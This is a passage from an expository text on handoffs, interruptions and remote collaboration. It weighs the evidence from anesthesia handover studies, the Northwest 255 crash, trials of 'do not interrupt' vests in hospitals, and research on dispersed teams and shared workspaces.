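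A deeper problem with the retrospective studies is that handovers don't happen at random. Long operations are more likely to run past the end of someone's shift, and they are more dangerous anyway. Suppose a hospital performs 8,000 short operations, of which 2% involve a handover and 1% end in death, and 2,000 long ones, of which 10% involve a handover and 4% end in death. Suppose also that handovers have no effect on the risk of death. About 2.7% of the patients with a handover would still die, compared with 1.6% of the others, so a handover would appear to raise the risk of death by about 70%.

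Real patients differ in this way. In *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied 102,156 heart operations in Ontario, 1,926 of which involved a complete change of anesthesiologist. The operations with a handover were more likely to last five hours or more (63%, compared with 33% of the rest) and to be emergencies (14.8%, compared with 5.2%). Within 30 days, 6.9% of the patients with a handover had died, compared with 2.2% of the others.

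Sun and colleagues tried to remove these differences by weighting. They estimated each patient's chance of a handover from characteristics such as age, illness and length of surgery, and gave more weight to patients whose actual treatment was unlikely given those characteristics. After weighting, the two groups looked similar on the recorded characteristics, and the gap in deaths was smaller but still large. Of the patients with a handover, 4.2% died, compared with 2.2% of those without one, and the risk of death was 1.89 times as high after a handover.

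However, weighting can only balance factors that the records contain. Sun and colleagues grouped operations into three bands by length, but within each band the longer ones could still be both riskier and more likely to involve a handover. Complications during surgery can also cause the handover. If a patient starts bleeding heavily in the fourth hour, the operation may last until the anesthesiologist's shift is over. If the patient then dies of the bleeding, the records will show a handover followed by a death.

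Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which patients would have a handover. The trial took place at 12 German centers, among patients with serious illnesses who were due to have major surgery lasting at least two hours. Physician's Weekly reports that 908 patients were assigned to change anesthesiologists completely and 909 to keep the same one. The researchers counted how many died, returned to the hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days. The odds of any of these outcomes were slightly lower after a handover (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10), but the difference could be due to chance.

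The separate outcomes reported in Medical Dialogues' *Handover anesthesia care does not impact mortality or postoperative complications* don't suggest hidden harm either. In the handover group, 19 patients died, compared with 30 in the other group. Readmission rates were 13% and 16%, respectively, and the rate of serious complications was 22% in both groups.

The trial makes it unlikely that planned handovers like these increase the odds by more than about 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a true figure of 1.44. But it is only one trial, and Zou and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias in one respect, because the supervisors knew which patients were to have a handover. Doctors who know that researchers are studying their handovers may also take more care over them, although the centers followed no common handover procedure. Because the patients were scheduled for surgery, the trial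 provides little evidence about a hurried change of doctors during an emergency, or about several changes in a row.

A handoff may do less harm in anesthesia than in other work. The patient, the monitors and the surgeons all stay in the room, so the incoming anesthesiologist can see much of the current state of the work and ask people who were there for the rest. The night shift on Piper Alpha couldn't see the valve. The trial is therefore weak evidence about handoffs in which the successor can't see the state of the work.

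### Where the alarming figures come from

Articles on handoffs often begin with much larger numbers. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a study of a structured handoff protocol, ineffective handoffs are responsible for 80% of serious medical errors and two thirds of sentinel events. A sentinel event is an unexpected event that kills or seriously harms a patient, or risks doing so.

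The two-thirds figure resembles a tally by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Communication failures account for more than 60% of the root causes that hospitals report to it for sentinel events. But that includes every kind of communication failure, such as a misheard order or a nurse who is afraid to speak up, not only failures in handoffs. Hospitals also report voluntarily, so the reported events may not be typical.

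The 80% figure appears to come from a Joint Commission estimate that about 80% of serious errors *involve* miscommunication when patients change hands. That is a weaker claim than saying handoffs cause those errors, because an error that involves a poor handoff can also have other causes. Researchers quoted in AHRQ's later review say that failed handovers usually contribute to a cascade of failures and are seldom the sole cause. The review also repeats a Joint Commission statement that communication failures in general, not just those at handoffs, were at least partly responsible for 30% of malpractice claims and more than 1,700 deaths over five years.

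AHRQ's handbook cites a more specific estimate from a study of incidents reported by surgeons. Communication breakdowns contributed to 43% of the incidents, and two thirds of those breakdowns concerned handoffs, so handoffs played some part in roughly 29% of the incidents. The surgeons chose which incidents to report, so even this figure may not hold for medical errors in general.

### What a newcomer can catch

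A handoff also brings in someone who has not spent hours getting used to the situation. As the previous section described, a person with a false belief explains away the evidence against it. A successor who doesn't yet hold the belief has less reason to do so. In an example from the nurses' handbook, a nurse taking over a patient sees no pain medication on the chart and asks about it. The outgoing nurse then realizes that she gave the patient morphine and forgot to write it down. Without the question, the patient might have received a second dose.

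That is a teaching example, and few studies have counted how often such things happen. Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2011 study by Maughan and colleagues of handoffs in an emergency department, covering almost 1,000 patients. The incoming doctors asked questions in about 40% of handoffs but corrected the outgoing doctor from the electronic record in only 0.3%, or about three patients if the researchers counted each patient separately, as seems likely. The researchers did not count mistakes that an incoming doctor found an hour later, when a fresh look might help most.

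Zou and colleagues' table also includes Terekhov and colleagues' study of 140,754 operations. Handovers made no clear difference in that study, but patients whose anesthesia provider took a break had slightly fewer deaths and complications (odds ratio 0.93). A break brings in a second person for a while and lets the first one rest. But providers probably take breaks when an operation is going well, so confounding could make a harmless practice look helpful here.

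Handoffs also let doctors rest. In UChicago Medicine's report, Vineet Arora, who co-wrote the interns' study, described the choice as one between a tired doctor who knows the patient and a rested one who may not. The German trial measured only the net effect of rest and lost information, so its finding of no increase in harm could mean that little information was lost, or that fresher doctors made up for what was lost.

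A newcomer's chance of catching anything also depends on whether she speaks up. Rayo, Mount-Campbell and colleagues observed 133 patient handovers in three intensive care units and counted how often the incoming clinician broke in with a question or comment. Clinicians with more training broke in less often.

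## Interruptions, resumption and forgotten intentions

An interruption resembles a handoff from a person to herself. She leaves a task unfinished and resumes it later. She keeps authority and responsibility for it, but she can forget what she had done and what she meant to do next. The situation may also have changed while she was away, and her partners may assume she has kept up with it.

### From the alert to the next action

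Suppose a nurse has just drawn a drug into a syringe and is about to label it when the phone rings. The ring is the *alert*, the few seconds before she picks up are the *interruption lag*, and the conversation is the interruption. The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of the call and her first action on the resumed task.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat the ring and the conversation as separate events because they expect the time between them to matter. While the phone is ringing, the nurse can still finish the label or memorize her place, but she probably can't do either once she is talking.

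After an interruption, a nurse's first action may be the wrong one. According to *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), people keep their place in a routine by combining a fading memory of the steps they have completed with lasting knowledge of the order of the steps. If the nurse no longer clearly remembers what she did just before the interruption, she may repeat a step, or assume she has done the next one and skip it.

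Steps that come after the main goal are especially easy to forget. People take their copies and leave the original in the photocopier, or take their cash and leave their card in the cash machine. Altmann and Trafton explain that wanting the cash reminds people of the steps that lead to it, and that this reminder stops once they have the cash.

Interruptions slow people down more reliably than they cause mistakes. In *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023), people resumed more slowly after an interruption but did not make more errors. Their tasks had only three or four steps. Some earlier experiments that found more errors used longer sequences, including one with seven steps.

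### Why the old goal loses

Many earlier theories assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a stack, like plates, so that a person who completes one goal finds the previous one waiting on top. Altmann and Trafton argue that people remember goals in the same way as they remember anything else. Goals fade, and they compete with one another. Each has a level of *activation*, and when a person asks herself what she was doing, the most active goal comes to mind. They approximate activation as

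activation = ln(*n*/√*T*),

where *n* is the number of times she has retrieved the goal and *T* is its age, here in seconds. Thinking about a goal strengthens it, and the passage of time weakens it.

Suppose the nurse thinks of the label ten times in the ten seconds before she answers the phone. The goal's activation is then ln(10/√10), or about 1.15. She talks for 90 seconds without thinking of it again. The goal is now 100 seconds old, so its activation is ln(10/10), which is 0. Altmann and Trafton use zero as the threshold below which a person can't retrieve a memory. In the last ten seconds of the call, the caller asks her to find a patient's chart, and she repeats this to herself ten times. The newer goal has an activation of about 1.15, so she hangs up and goes to look for the chart.

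The formula assumes evenly spaced retrievals, but all of the nurse's came at the start. The full equation divides each retrieval's contribution by the square root of its age. On the same scale, it puts the activation of the old goal, the label, at about −0.67, so the approximation overstates its strength. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the newer goal is usually, but not always, the more active one.

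The nurse would have to think of the label about 22 more times to bring it level with the chart. In the model this takes only about two seconds, because a person concentrating on a goal can retrieve it ten times a second. She has two seconds to spare, but no reason to start thinking about the label.

A *cue* can give her one. When she notices something she associates with the goal, the goal becomes more active. But she must have formed the association before she turned away, by noticing the cue while she had the goal in mind. A cue also works poorly if it reminds her of many other things. If she looks at the unlabeled syringe as the phone rings, seeing it again may bring the label back to mind. The syringe won't help if a colleague has tidied it away, and may not help much if it is lying among five others.

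Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must often suspend one goal to pursue another. According to the model, players should spend one to two seconds fixing each new goal in memory. If they spent less time, they would lose the goal, and if they spent more, it would interfere with later ones. Players actually took about 2.4 seconds per goal, including the time they needed to work out the next one. This is a rough match, and nobody interrupted the players, so the experiment did not test the model's predictions about interruptions.

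Later experiments supported parts of this theory. Hodgetts and Jones found in 2006 that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption, as expected if goals fade. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, which suggests that time is not the only cause. In another experiment, people who had eight seconds' warning of an interruption prepared more and resumed faster than people who had none, although those without a warning got faster with practice.

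The model fits less well when the task keeps changing during the interruption. It predicts that people with greater working memory capacity, who can hold more in mind at once, will resume both faster and more accurately. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), they resumed more accurately but no faster. On a changing task, even someone who remembers exactly what she was doing has to find out what has happened since, so a long resumption lag may mean that she is checking.

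### Remembering to do something later

The nurse's label depends on *prospective memory*, which is remembering to carry out an intention later, at the right moment. Unlike a student answering an exam question, the nurse has to remember the label without anyone asking about it. Researchers reviewed 75 reports of memory failures in airline cockpits and found that all but one involved prospective memory.

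Key Dismukes, a psychologist at NASA, looked at the 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which investigators named crew error as a cause. He reports in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* that forgetting a normal step played a pivotal role in five of them. His group also studied Boeing 737 crews by reading their procedures, attending their training at two airlines and observing flights from the cockpit jump seat.

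Operational work strains prospective memory partly because people often must put off a step while they handle several other tasks. Dismukes and Nowinski's *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* describes a controller at Los Angeles International Airport in 1991 who told a commuter plane to wait on a runway while she cleared other aircraft to cross the far end. One of those aircraft was on the wrong radio frequency, which caused delays, and haze and glare made it hard to see. She forgot about the waiting plane and cleared another to land, and the two collided.

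Habit creates a different difficulty because people don't normally decide to do each step of a routine, such as putting the key in the ignition when driving. Without a conscious intention, they have little to remember if the usual cue is missing. In research described by Medical Xpress (2012), Dismukes and colleagues found that pilots interrupted during critical preflight tasks had gone on to the next task without realizing they hadn't finished the earlier one.

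A laboratory simulation of air traffic control separated the effect of waiting from that of being interrupted. Participants sometimes had to remember to depart from their routine when they passed an aircraft to the next sector. They forgot more often when they had to wait longer, with waits between 37 and 117 seconds. An interruption during the wait made no difference to whether they remembered or how quickly they acted. But while they had something to remember, they were worse at spotting aircraft on conflicting paths and slower to pass other aircraft to the next sector. Deferring an action therefore carries a risk even without an interruption, and some of the harm blamed on interruptions may come from the longer wait.

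### Northwest 255

On the evening of August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wings help a plane fly at low speed. The plane hit a light pole beyond the runway and crashed, killing 156 people, two of them on the ground. A four-year-old child was the only person on board who survived.

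The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the taxi to the runway in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988). The first officer normally lowered the flaps soon after the plane began to taxi. That evening the airport had just switched runways, so at about that time he had to listen to a new recording of airport information. The captain then asked whether they could use their assigned runway, the shortest of the three available, and the first officer had to look up the weight limit in a manual. The captain also missed a turn, and they needed a new route. By then the plane was well past the point where the first officer usually lowered the flaps.

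Neither pilot called for the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps. The other checklists before takeoff had natural triggers, such as closing the cabin door, starting the last engine, or reaching the line where planes wait to enter the runway. Crews could do the taxi checklist at any time while taxiing, and the printed card did not show whether they had done it. An alarm should have warned the pilots, but it had no electrical power, for reasons the NTSB could not determine.

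The NTSB also could not establish why the first officer left the flaps up. He may have delayed on purpose, expecting the new runway to require a different setting. He may also have believed he had already lowered them, because he had always done so by that stage of the taxi. Two other Northwest first officers who watched the takeoff from nearby planes at dusk said the flaps were out, and one added, "which is normal." The NTSB trusted the flight recorder and the wreckage instead.

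The first officer was not required to tell the captain when he lowered the flaps, so the captain could not treat his silence as evidence that he had lowered them. The checklist was the only procedure that required both men to look at the flap setting.

The NTSB named the failure to use that checklist as the probable cause and urged airlines to follow procedures more strictly. The captain had not called for three of the checklists, so the crew depended on the first officer's memory. Stricter discipline would have given the pilots another chance to catch the omission. But a busy captain also has to remember to call for a checklist, and the taxi checklist wasn't tied to a fixed moment that would have prompted him.

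### How an interruption spreads

During the same taxi, the first officer also missed an instruction. Twenty-five seconds after the airport recording began playing on his radio channel, the ground controller gave him a route and a new radio frequency. He repeated the route but not the frequency, and he did not switch to it. When the plane went past its turn, the controller could not reach the crew. An interruption can start a fundamental common ground breakdown because a distracted person may miss an update that their partner assumes they received.

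In *Huh, what did they say again?* (Hensen, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 72 students listened to lists of 15 words, stopping after the fifth or tenth word to spend a minute on another task. They later recalled 45.3% of the words if that task was simple tapping, and 42.1% if it required decisions. They also recalled less if the interruption came late, when they had more words to keep in mind. Students responded more slowly on the interrupting task too, taking 645 milliseconds, compared with 590 when they did that task alone.

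The differences in recall amount to about half a word per list. Hensen and colleagues had no uninterrupted lists, so they could show which interruptions are worse but not how much an interruption reduces recall. The recording also did not resume until the students came back. At work, colleagues may keep talking while someone answers the phone, and she may miss part of what they say.

Partners can deal more easily with an absence they can see. The attending anesthesiologist had plainly missed something while he was out of the operating room, but the first officer in the fuel leak simulation never left his seat, so the others had less reason to suspect that he had missed anything. Partners can also be wrong about whether an interrupted task was finished. Someone who saw the nurse pick up the syringe may assume she labeled it.

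### Interruptions and medication errors

Johanna Westbrook, who studies patient safety in Australia, has led some of the best-known work on interruptions in hospitals. For *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues observed 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they gave 4,271 doses. Each interruption was associated with a 12.7% increase in clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of doses given without interruption and 38.9% of those interrupted three times.

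However, the error rate for all interrupted doses combined was about 24.7%, slightly lower than for uninterrupted doses. The harm appears among doses interrupted several times and in the study's statistical model, so a single interruption may not matter much. Complicated cases could also cause both more interruptions and more errors. Most errors had other causes. Nurses made about three clinical errors for every ten uninterrupted doses, according to a summary from Macquarie University.

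Many hospitals have tried vests or signs asking people not to disturb nurses. *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, reports a 2017 trial of such measures at a hospital in Adelaide. Four of eight wards, chosen at random, used vests, reminders, training for staff and patients, and ways of diverting interruptions. Interruptions unrelated to the medication fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses on those wards. After adjustment for changes on the other wards, the reduction was 15 per 100. Nurses complained that the vests were hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48% of survey respondents would have supported them as hospital policy.

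The trial did not measure errors, but the Sydney figures allow a rough estimate. If each interruption actually causes a 12.7% increase in errors, avoiding 15 interruptions per 100 doses would prevent about 2% of errors, lowering a rate of 25 per 100 doses to about 24.5. That effect would probably be too small to detect even in a trial with thousands of doses.

Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, counted errors in 29 units at four French hospitals. Nurses made errors in 7.09% of doses in the units with vests and 6.23% in the units without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vests did not clearly reduce interruptions either. The share of doses with an interruption rose from 13.4% to 15.0% in the units that introduced vests and fell from 23.8% to 20.8% in the units that did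 not.

The French trial was designed to detect a 45% drop in errors, so it can't rule out a small benefit. It also gives little support to the idea that interruptions were an important cause of error in these units. During the main part of the trial, nurses made errors in 6.9% of doses with an interruption and 6.5% of doses without one.

Other studies have found larger benefits, but most had weaker designs. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021) lists 11 studies in which such measures reduced interruptions and five in which they reduced medication errors. It warns that few of the studies were randomized trials, and that one of those found no significant change in either interruptions or errors.

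### Protected periods, reminders and placeholders

Protected periods can also keep out information a person needs. Before the trial in Adelaide, about 12% of interruptions concerned the medication the nurse was giving, and some of these may have been corrections. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which patients said that the vests discouraged them from speaking to nurses about urgent matters. At Detroit, the crew of flight 255 needed to know about the new runway and the warnings of sudden changes in the wind. A rule against interruptions should therefore make clear that people may still interrupt to correct a mistake or report a danger.

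A brief delay may be safer than a ban. If a colleague who needs the nurse waits a few seconds, she can finish the label or look at the syringe and think about what comes next. Altmann and Trafton suggest training people to respond to alerts this way, and the experiment with eight seconds' warning gives some reason to expect this to help. Nobody can wait in a real emergency, and the nurse may then need something other than her own memory to remind her.

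Reminders are most useful when they arrive just as the person can act. The takeoff alarm on flight 255 would have sounded at such a moment if it had worked. But alarms that go off too often become interruptions themselves, and people may disable them. The NTSB could not rule out that the crew had cut power to the warning system to silence a different alarm.

A *placeholder* is something visible that marks an unfinished step. Some airlines already used checklists with placeholders at the time of the Detroit crash. In one design, the pilot moved a slide over each completed item, and in another he switched off a light. The checklist was fixed in the cockpit, so both pilots could see what remained to be done without having to infer it from each other's silence. A placeholder can still mislead if someone moves the slide out of habit without checking the flaps.

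Airlines can also change procedures so that pilots have less to remember. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe how one airline revised its steps before takeoff. Under the old procedure, the first officer silently ran through a short checklist from memory after the engines started, then announced that it was complete. The airline mainly wanted to give pilots fewer tasks to juggle and fewer steps to remember for later.

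Aids designed for particular steps reduced errors in at least one simulation. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, researchers interrupted nurses in a mock chemotherapy clinic, then developed aids with users and tested them. Before the aids, 16 of 18 interrupted nurses made errors when checking the volume of a drug in a syringe, and 17 of 18 when checking the volume programmed into a pump. With the aids, 11 of 19, still more than half, made errors on each task. The improvement is larger than either vest trial would suggest, but the groups were small.

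## Working apart and at different times

Colleagues in different buildings are out of each other's sight all day, and colleagues in distant time zones may never be at work at the same time. They miss many things that people in a shared room learn without being told. When a nurse leaves her task for a minute or two to answer the phone, for example, the people around her can see why.

### What people in one room learn without asking

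When an airline captain reaches across the cockpit and lowers the landing-gear lever, the first officer sees the movement without having to pay attention. The captain only means to lower the wheels, but now both pilots know they are coming down. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) borrow this example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. They define *workspace awareness* as the up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace, and break it down into simple questions.

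| | The present | The past |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who is here, and who is doing that? | Who was here, and when? |
| What | What are they doing, to which object, and with what goal? | What have they been doing? |
| Where | Where are they working and looking, and what can they see and reach? | Where have they been? |
| How | | How did this object come to be in this state? |
| When | | When did that happen? |

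People find the answers partly by watching each other. In one study of piloting teams, pilots spent over 60% of their time looking at their partner's display while the partner was using it. People also watch the objects they share. At Calgary's air traffic control center, the departures controller can't follow everything the arrivals controller does, but can see a plane's status change from "approaching" to "landed." And people listen to conversations meant for others and to the comments their colleagues mutter as they work.

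This knowledge also helps people choose when to speak. In a financial dealing room, dealers time a remark for when a colleague finishes writing a ticket or swallows a mouthful of lunch. People at one site also know who is around and who is talking with whom. Dourish (1992), in *Portholes*, says this may lead to informal conversations that groups spread over several sites miss.

Most of this disappears when two people draw on a shared electronic whiteboard from different places. Each sees the other's hand only as a pointer on the screen, and once they scroll to different parts of the drawing, they have to ask where the other is working. Gutwin and Greenberg point out that what people already know directs where they look next. Someone who has lost track of a partner also has less idea where to look.

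### What each medium leaves out

Clark and Brennan compare media by eight properties. They call these properties constraints because when a medium lacks one, people have to ground what they say another way.

- *Copresence*: the partners share the same physical surroundings.
- *Visibility*: they can see each other.
- *Audibility*: they communicate by speaking.
- *Cotemporality*: one receives a message at about the time the other produces it.
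- *Simultaneity*: both can send and receive at once.
- *Sequentiality*: their turns stay in order, with nothing unrelated in between.
- *Reviewability*: the receiver can go back to a message later.
- *Revisability*: the sender can change a message before the receiver sees it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six. The telephone lacks copresence and visibility, and email has only the last two.

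Suppose Rosa asks Tom to take the old prices out of a catalog. She means last year's prices, but he thinks she means the prices before a discount. If they are sitting side by side, she sees him select the wrong column and stops him within seconds. On the phone, she can stop him just as fast, but only if he describes what he is doing or asks which prices she means.

Working by email, Tom deletes the wrong column and replies "Done." Rosa may not find the mistake until she opens the catalog the next day. She then has to write again and wait for Tom to read her message, and he may have to redo any work he has since based on the error. Clark and Brennan observe that faults tend to lead to more faults, and that corrections by a partner take a lot of effort when messages are not received as they are produced. It therefore makes sense to spend longer wording an email than a spoken request.

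Clark and Brennan did not classify shared documents, which people can use at the same time or at different times. If Rosa has the catalog open while Tom edits it, she can catch the error almost as fast as if she were beside him. If she opens it the next day, the error has had as long to spread as it would by email. The change history would show her what Tom deleted and let her restore it, but it wouldn't show what he thought she had asked for.

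### Status reports or the work itself

Rosa could ask Tom to report each change he makes. *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) gives three reasons why separate reports work poorly. Writing them is extra work that benefits other people. The writer has to guess what will be relevant to colleagues whose tasks may be quite different. The writer also controls when the information arrives, so readers may not have it when they need it.

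Dourish and Bellotti prefer *shared feedback*, which lets people see each other's activity in the shared work itself. Software collects the information as people work, and colleagues look at it when it matters to them, so they don't all have to be present at once. For example, a mark in the margin can show a latecomer where someone has changed the text.

Their evidence comes from groups of three designers who used a shared text editor called ShrEdit to plan an unstaffed post office. The designers sat in separate rooms, and each could see the others' text appear as they typed. They moved easily between working alone and working together. One would often stop typing to watch the others, then join in with a comment or correction.

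The designers also talked constantly over an audio link. They announced what they were doing, warned each other about changes, and asked "What are you doing?" when they couldn't tell. Dourish and Bellotti based their account on recordings of four groups, none of which used written reports instead. The study therefore shows that people can coordinate well without reports if they can see the work and talk, but it doesn't show that reports would have been worse.

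Nova and colleagues, whose students hunted for a virtual object on a campus, had earlier compared groups whose tablets could display their partners' locations automatically with groups whose tablets could not. They concluded that telling partners one's own position could be more powerful than displaying it automatically, because it also conveyed intention. Software can record what people do more easily than why they do it. For example, an automatic dot on a map shows where someone is, but he can draw an arrow to show where he means to go.

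### Thirteen student teams

Catherine Cramton's *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (2001) describes what happened to common ground in 13 teams of six graduate students who had to work almost entirely through messages. Each team had two students from George Mason University in Virginia, two from Texas Christian University, and two from a university in Canada, Australia or Portugal. The teams had seven weeks to invent an internet business, write a plan for it, and prepare either a presentation for investors or an online storefront.

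Cramton collected 1,649 emails, records of online chats, and 26 papers in which students analyzed events in their own teams. She examined episodes of conflict, frustration or confusion, and worked out from the messages what each person knew at the time. She found five kinds of failure in what she calls mutual knowledge, which is roughly the same as common ground.

| Kind of failure | Teams with a serious problem | Teams with some problem |
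|---|---|---|
| Not conveying or remembering facts about each site's circumstances | 7 | 3 |
| Information reaching only part of the team | 9 | 3 |
| Disagreement about which information mattered most | 3 | 6 |
| Some members getting information faster than others | 3 | 5 |
| Uncertainty about what silence meant | 6 | 7 |

In four teams, members dropped out of contact during what turned out to be their spring break. One of these students, Anna, believed she had warned her partners by email, but Cramton could not find the message. In another team, a student did warn her partners, but they kept sending her urgent requests while she was away. A third team argued over whether to hold online chats. The two Virginia members thought a phone call would be more efficient, and never learned that their Texas partners' instructor was grading the Texas students on their use of chat.

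The worst misunderstanding involved two students whom Cramton calls Paul and Don. Paul's mailing list had a stranger's address in place of Don's, and the stranger never told Paul about the mistake. Paul sent six emails that he thought had gone to the whole team. He then spent several hours comparing chat rooms and recommended one. Within hours, Don proposed a different one, which Paul took as resentment of his initiative. But Don had received nothing from Paul before getting a short note asking whether his address was right. Paul eventually corrected the list, but he still described the episode as a power struggle.

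Even members who received the same message could take different things from it. One student used a postscript to a four-paragraph email to ask for a change to the team's web page, and the recipient later insisted that he had never heard of the request. He either did not notice it or did not think it important enough to remember.

### What silence meant

Cramton lists nine things that silence meant at one time or another. A silent partner might agree, strongly disagree or not care. He might be out of town, busy or unable to get online. He might not know how to raise a delicate matter, or might not have noticed the question or realized that anyone wanted an answer. In a shared room, an empty chair or a puzzled face would rule out several of these explanations. At a distance they all look the same, so silence is even weaker evidence that a partner has understood and agreed.

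In one team, each side misread the other's silence. Lisa, in Portugal, suggested a business idea. Her American partners discussed it by email without copying her, and they liked it but decided it was too complex. She heard nothing until the team voted for a different idea. The two members in Portugal then went quiet, and the Americans took this for consent. When the Americans finally asked, the two replied that the others had already decided everything and that they knew nothing about the chosen idea.

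Clark and Brennan argued that delays that would cripple a conversation go unnoticed in email. That is reasonable for an hour's delay, but Cramton's students noticed silences of several days and drew conclusions from them. In another team, the American members miscalculated the time difference with Portugal by an hour. Over two weeks, the Portuguese members arrived at the agreed time for four chats and found nobody there, and a teammate attributed the missed meetings to an unwillingness to work.

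### Why they blamed people first

Cramton gives two reasons why the students blamed their partners' characters before their circumstances. First, they didn't know the circumstances. Anna's partners, for example, had never heard about the spring break. Second, working out how a situation looks from three sites, with delays between them, is mentally demanding, and psychologists have found that people under heavy mental load are more likely to explain behavior by personality. Cramton did not measure the students' mental load, so this part of her account relies on other people's experiments.

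She also describes studies by the psychologist Rolv Blakar and his colleagues, in which one family member had to guide another through a city without either knowing that their maps differed. Some pairs questioned the maps, while others blamed each other's explanations. The researchers suggested that questioning the situation tends to resolve such conflicts better, because it leads people to change how they communicate.

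Blame also spread from individuals to everyone at the same site, and students called remote partners "lackadaisical" or "aggressive." Hostile coalitions formed in seven of the 13 teams. Some members refused to send work to the third site, which left the teams with even less common ground.

Trouble over silence doesn't by itself explain which teams split into coalitions. In Cramton's table, coalitions formed in three of the six teams with serious trouble over silence and in four of the other seven. Differences in speed look more important, since all three teams with serious differences had a lot of coalition activity. This fits Cramton's suggestion that a subgroup whose replies always come late may become a scapegoat, but three teams are too few to establish it.

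The failures were not clearly related to grades. One team accepted a project idea that two of its members had never received, yet it earned the second-highest average grade with only 65 messages. One of those two members was irritated but wrote that some confusion was to be expected in a team that relied on email. Cramton thinks it mattered that members gave each other the benefit of the doubt.

Her study had no comparison group that worked in one place, so it can't show how much of this trouble distance caused. She was also the main judge of what the messages meant. The students could not travel or hold video calls, and they paid for their own phone calls, so the failures may be less common in teams with better ways to talk.

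### Later evidence from workplaces

*Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2020) provides a comparison that Cramton lacked, between colleagues who shared a room and colleagues who did not. It studied emergency calls to Greater Manchester Police. A call handler wrote a description of each incident in an electronic log, and a radio operator read it and sent an officer. Between 2009 and 2012 the staff worked in four buildings, and a computer gave each call to the next free handler, so chance determined whether the handler and the operator were in the same room.

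Every operator could read the log and send the handler electronic messages, but only those in the same room could also ask in person. Officers reached incidents 2% sooner when the operator and handler shared a room, but handlers spent 2.5% longer unavailable for new calls because they were helping operators. The benefit was larger when the operator and handler sat closer together, and the same pairs lost their advantage when they no longer shared a room.

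A reorganization in 2012 then separated all handlers from all operators, and response times for violent crimes rose by 8%, or about a minute. This figure is less certain than the 2%, because a reorganization can change other things too. Battiston and colleagues also could not tell whether speaking aloud, seeing each other or getting an immediate answer helped most, and they suggest that a telephone might have had a similar effect.

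Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied the 2020 shift to remote work in *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), using the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States. Some had already worked remotely before the pandemic, which helped the researchers separate the effects of remote work from the pandemic's other effects. Remote work made collaboration networks more siloed and reduced real-time communication, including hours in scheduled meetings, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?* Common ground should be harder to maintain under these conditions, but the data do not show whether people misunderstood each other more often.

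Working apart can also reduce interruptions, because colleagues can't walk over for an instant answer. Home workers interviewed for *Is working from home the new workplace panacea?* missed being able to do this, but several also reported fewer disruptions than in the office.

Teams can also adapt. *GitLab* (Choudhury, Crowston and colleagues, 2020) describes a software company with no office and more than 1,000 employees in over 60 countries, who rely heavily on messages and documents that others can read later. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* reports that employees at a fully remote company in Japan produced more when their teammates had been there longer. Newer employees benefited most, while more communication brought no comparable gain. The researchers think experienced teammates helped because they knew who knew what.

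### Why a shared record is not enough

The operators in Manchester had a complete shared log and still gained from asking questions. Battiston and colleagues explain that the log was sometimes unclear or too long. Handlers wrote far more than an operator needed to choose an officer, and seldom in the most useful order, so an operator could often get the important points faster by asking the handler than by searching the text.

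A record also may not be common ground at all. In Clark's account, a shared basis must show everyone that everyone else has seen it. A file in a shared folder doesn't show this, because each person knows only that the others could have read it. That leaves them at the lowest levels of the joint action ladder.

Even when everyone has read the text, its meaning for the work can change. Suppose a team's plan includes the rule "Do not change the customer list until the audit is finished." In March everyone reads it and agrees. In April the auditors finish but announce a second audit. One member thinks the rule has expired, and another thinks it now covers the second audit, though both can quote it correctly. They won't see the disagreement in the change history either, because it records edits to the text, and nobody has edited that sentence.

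To deal with stale text, Nova and colleagues' game made players' notes on the shared map fade and disappear after four minutes. This would suit a report of someone's position, but not a rule that has to last until a certain event. For such a rule, it would help to record the reason for it and who will check whether it still applies.

### Feeds, histories and meetings

A change history takes little effort until someone consults it, and people can look up exactly what they need. But someone who has no idea that a decision has changed has no reason to open the history or ask a question.

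An activity feed, which shows everyone a stream of recent changes, can reach such a person, but it takes longer to read as the team grows. If six people each post five updates a day and an update takes 20 seconds to read, each person spends about eight minutes a day reading the others' updates. With 30 people, each spends about 48 minutes. Many will start skimming, and they can then miss an important change, as happened with the postscript in Cramton's study. She recommends sending everyone the same information where possible, but warns that this could overwhelm them.

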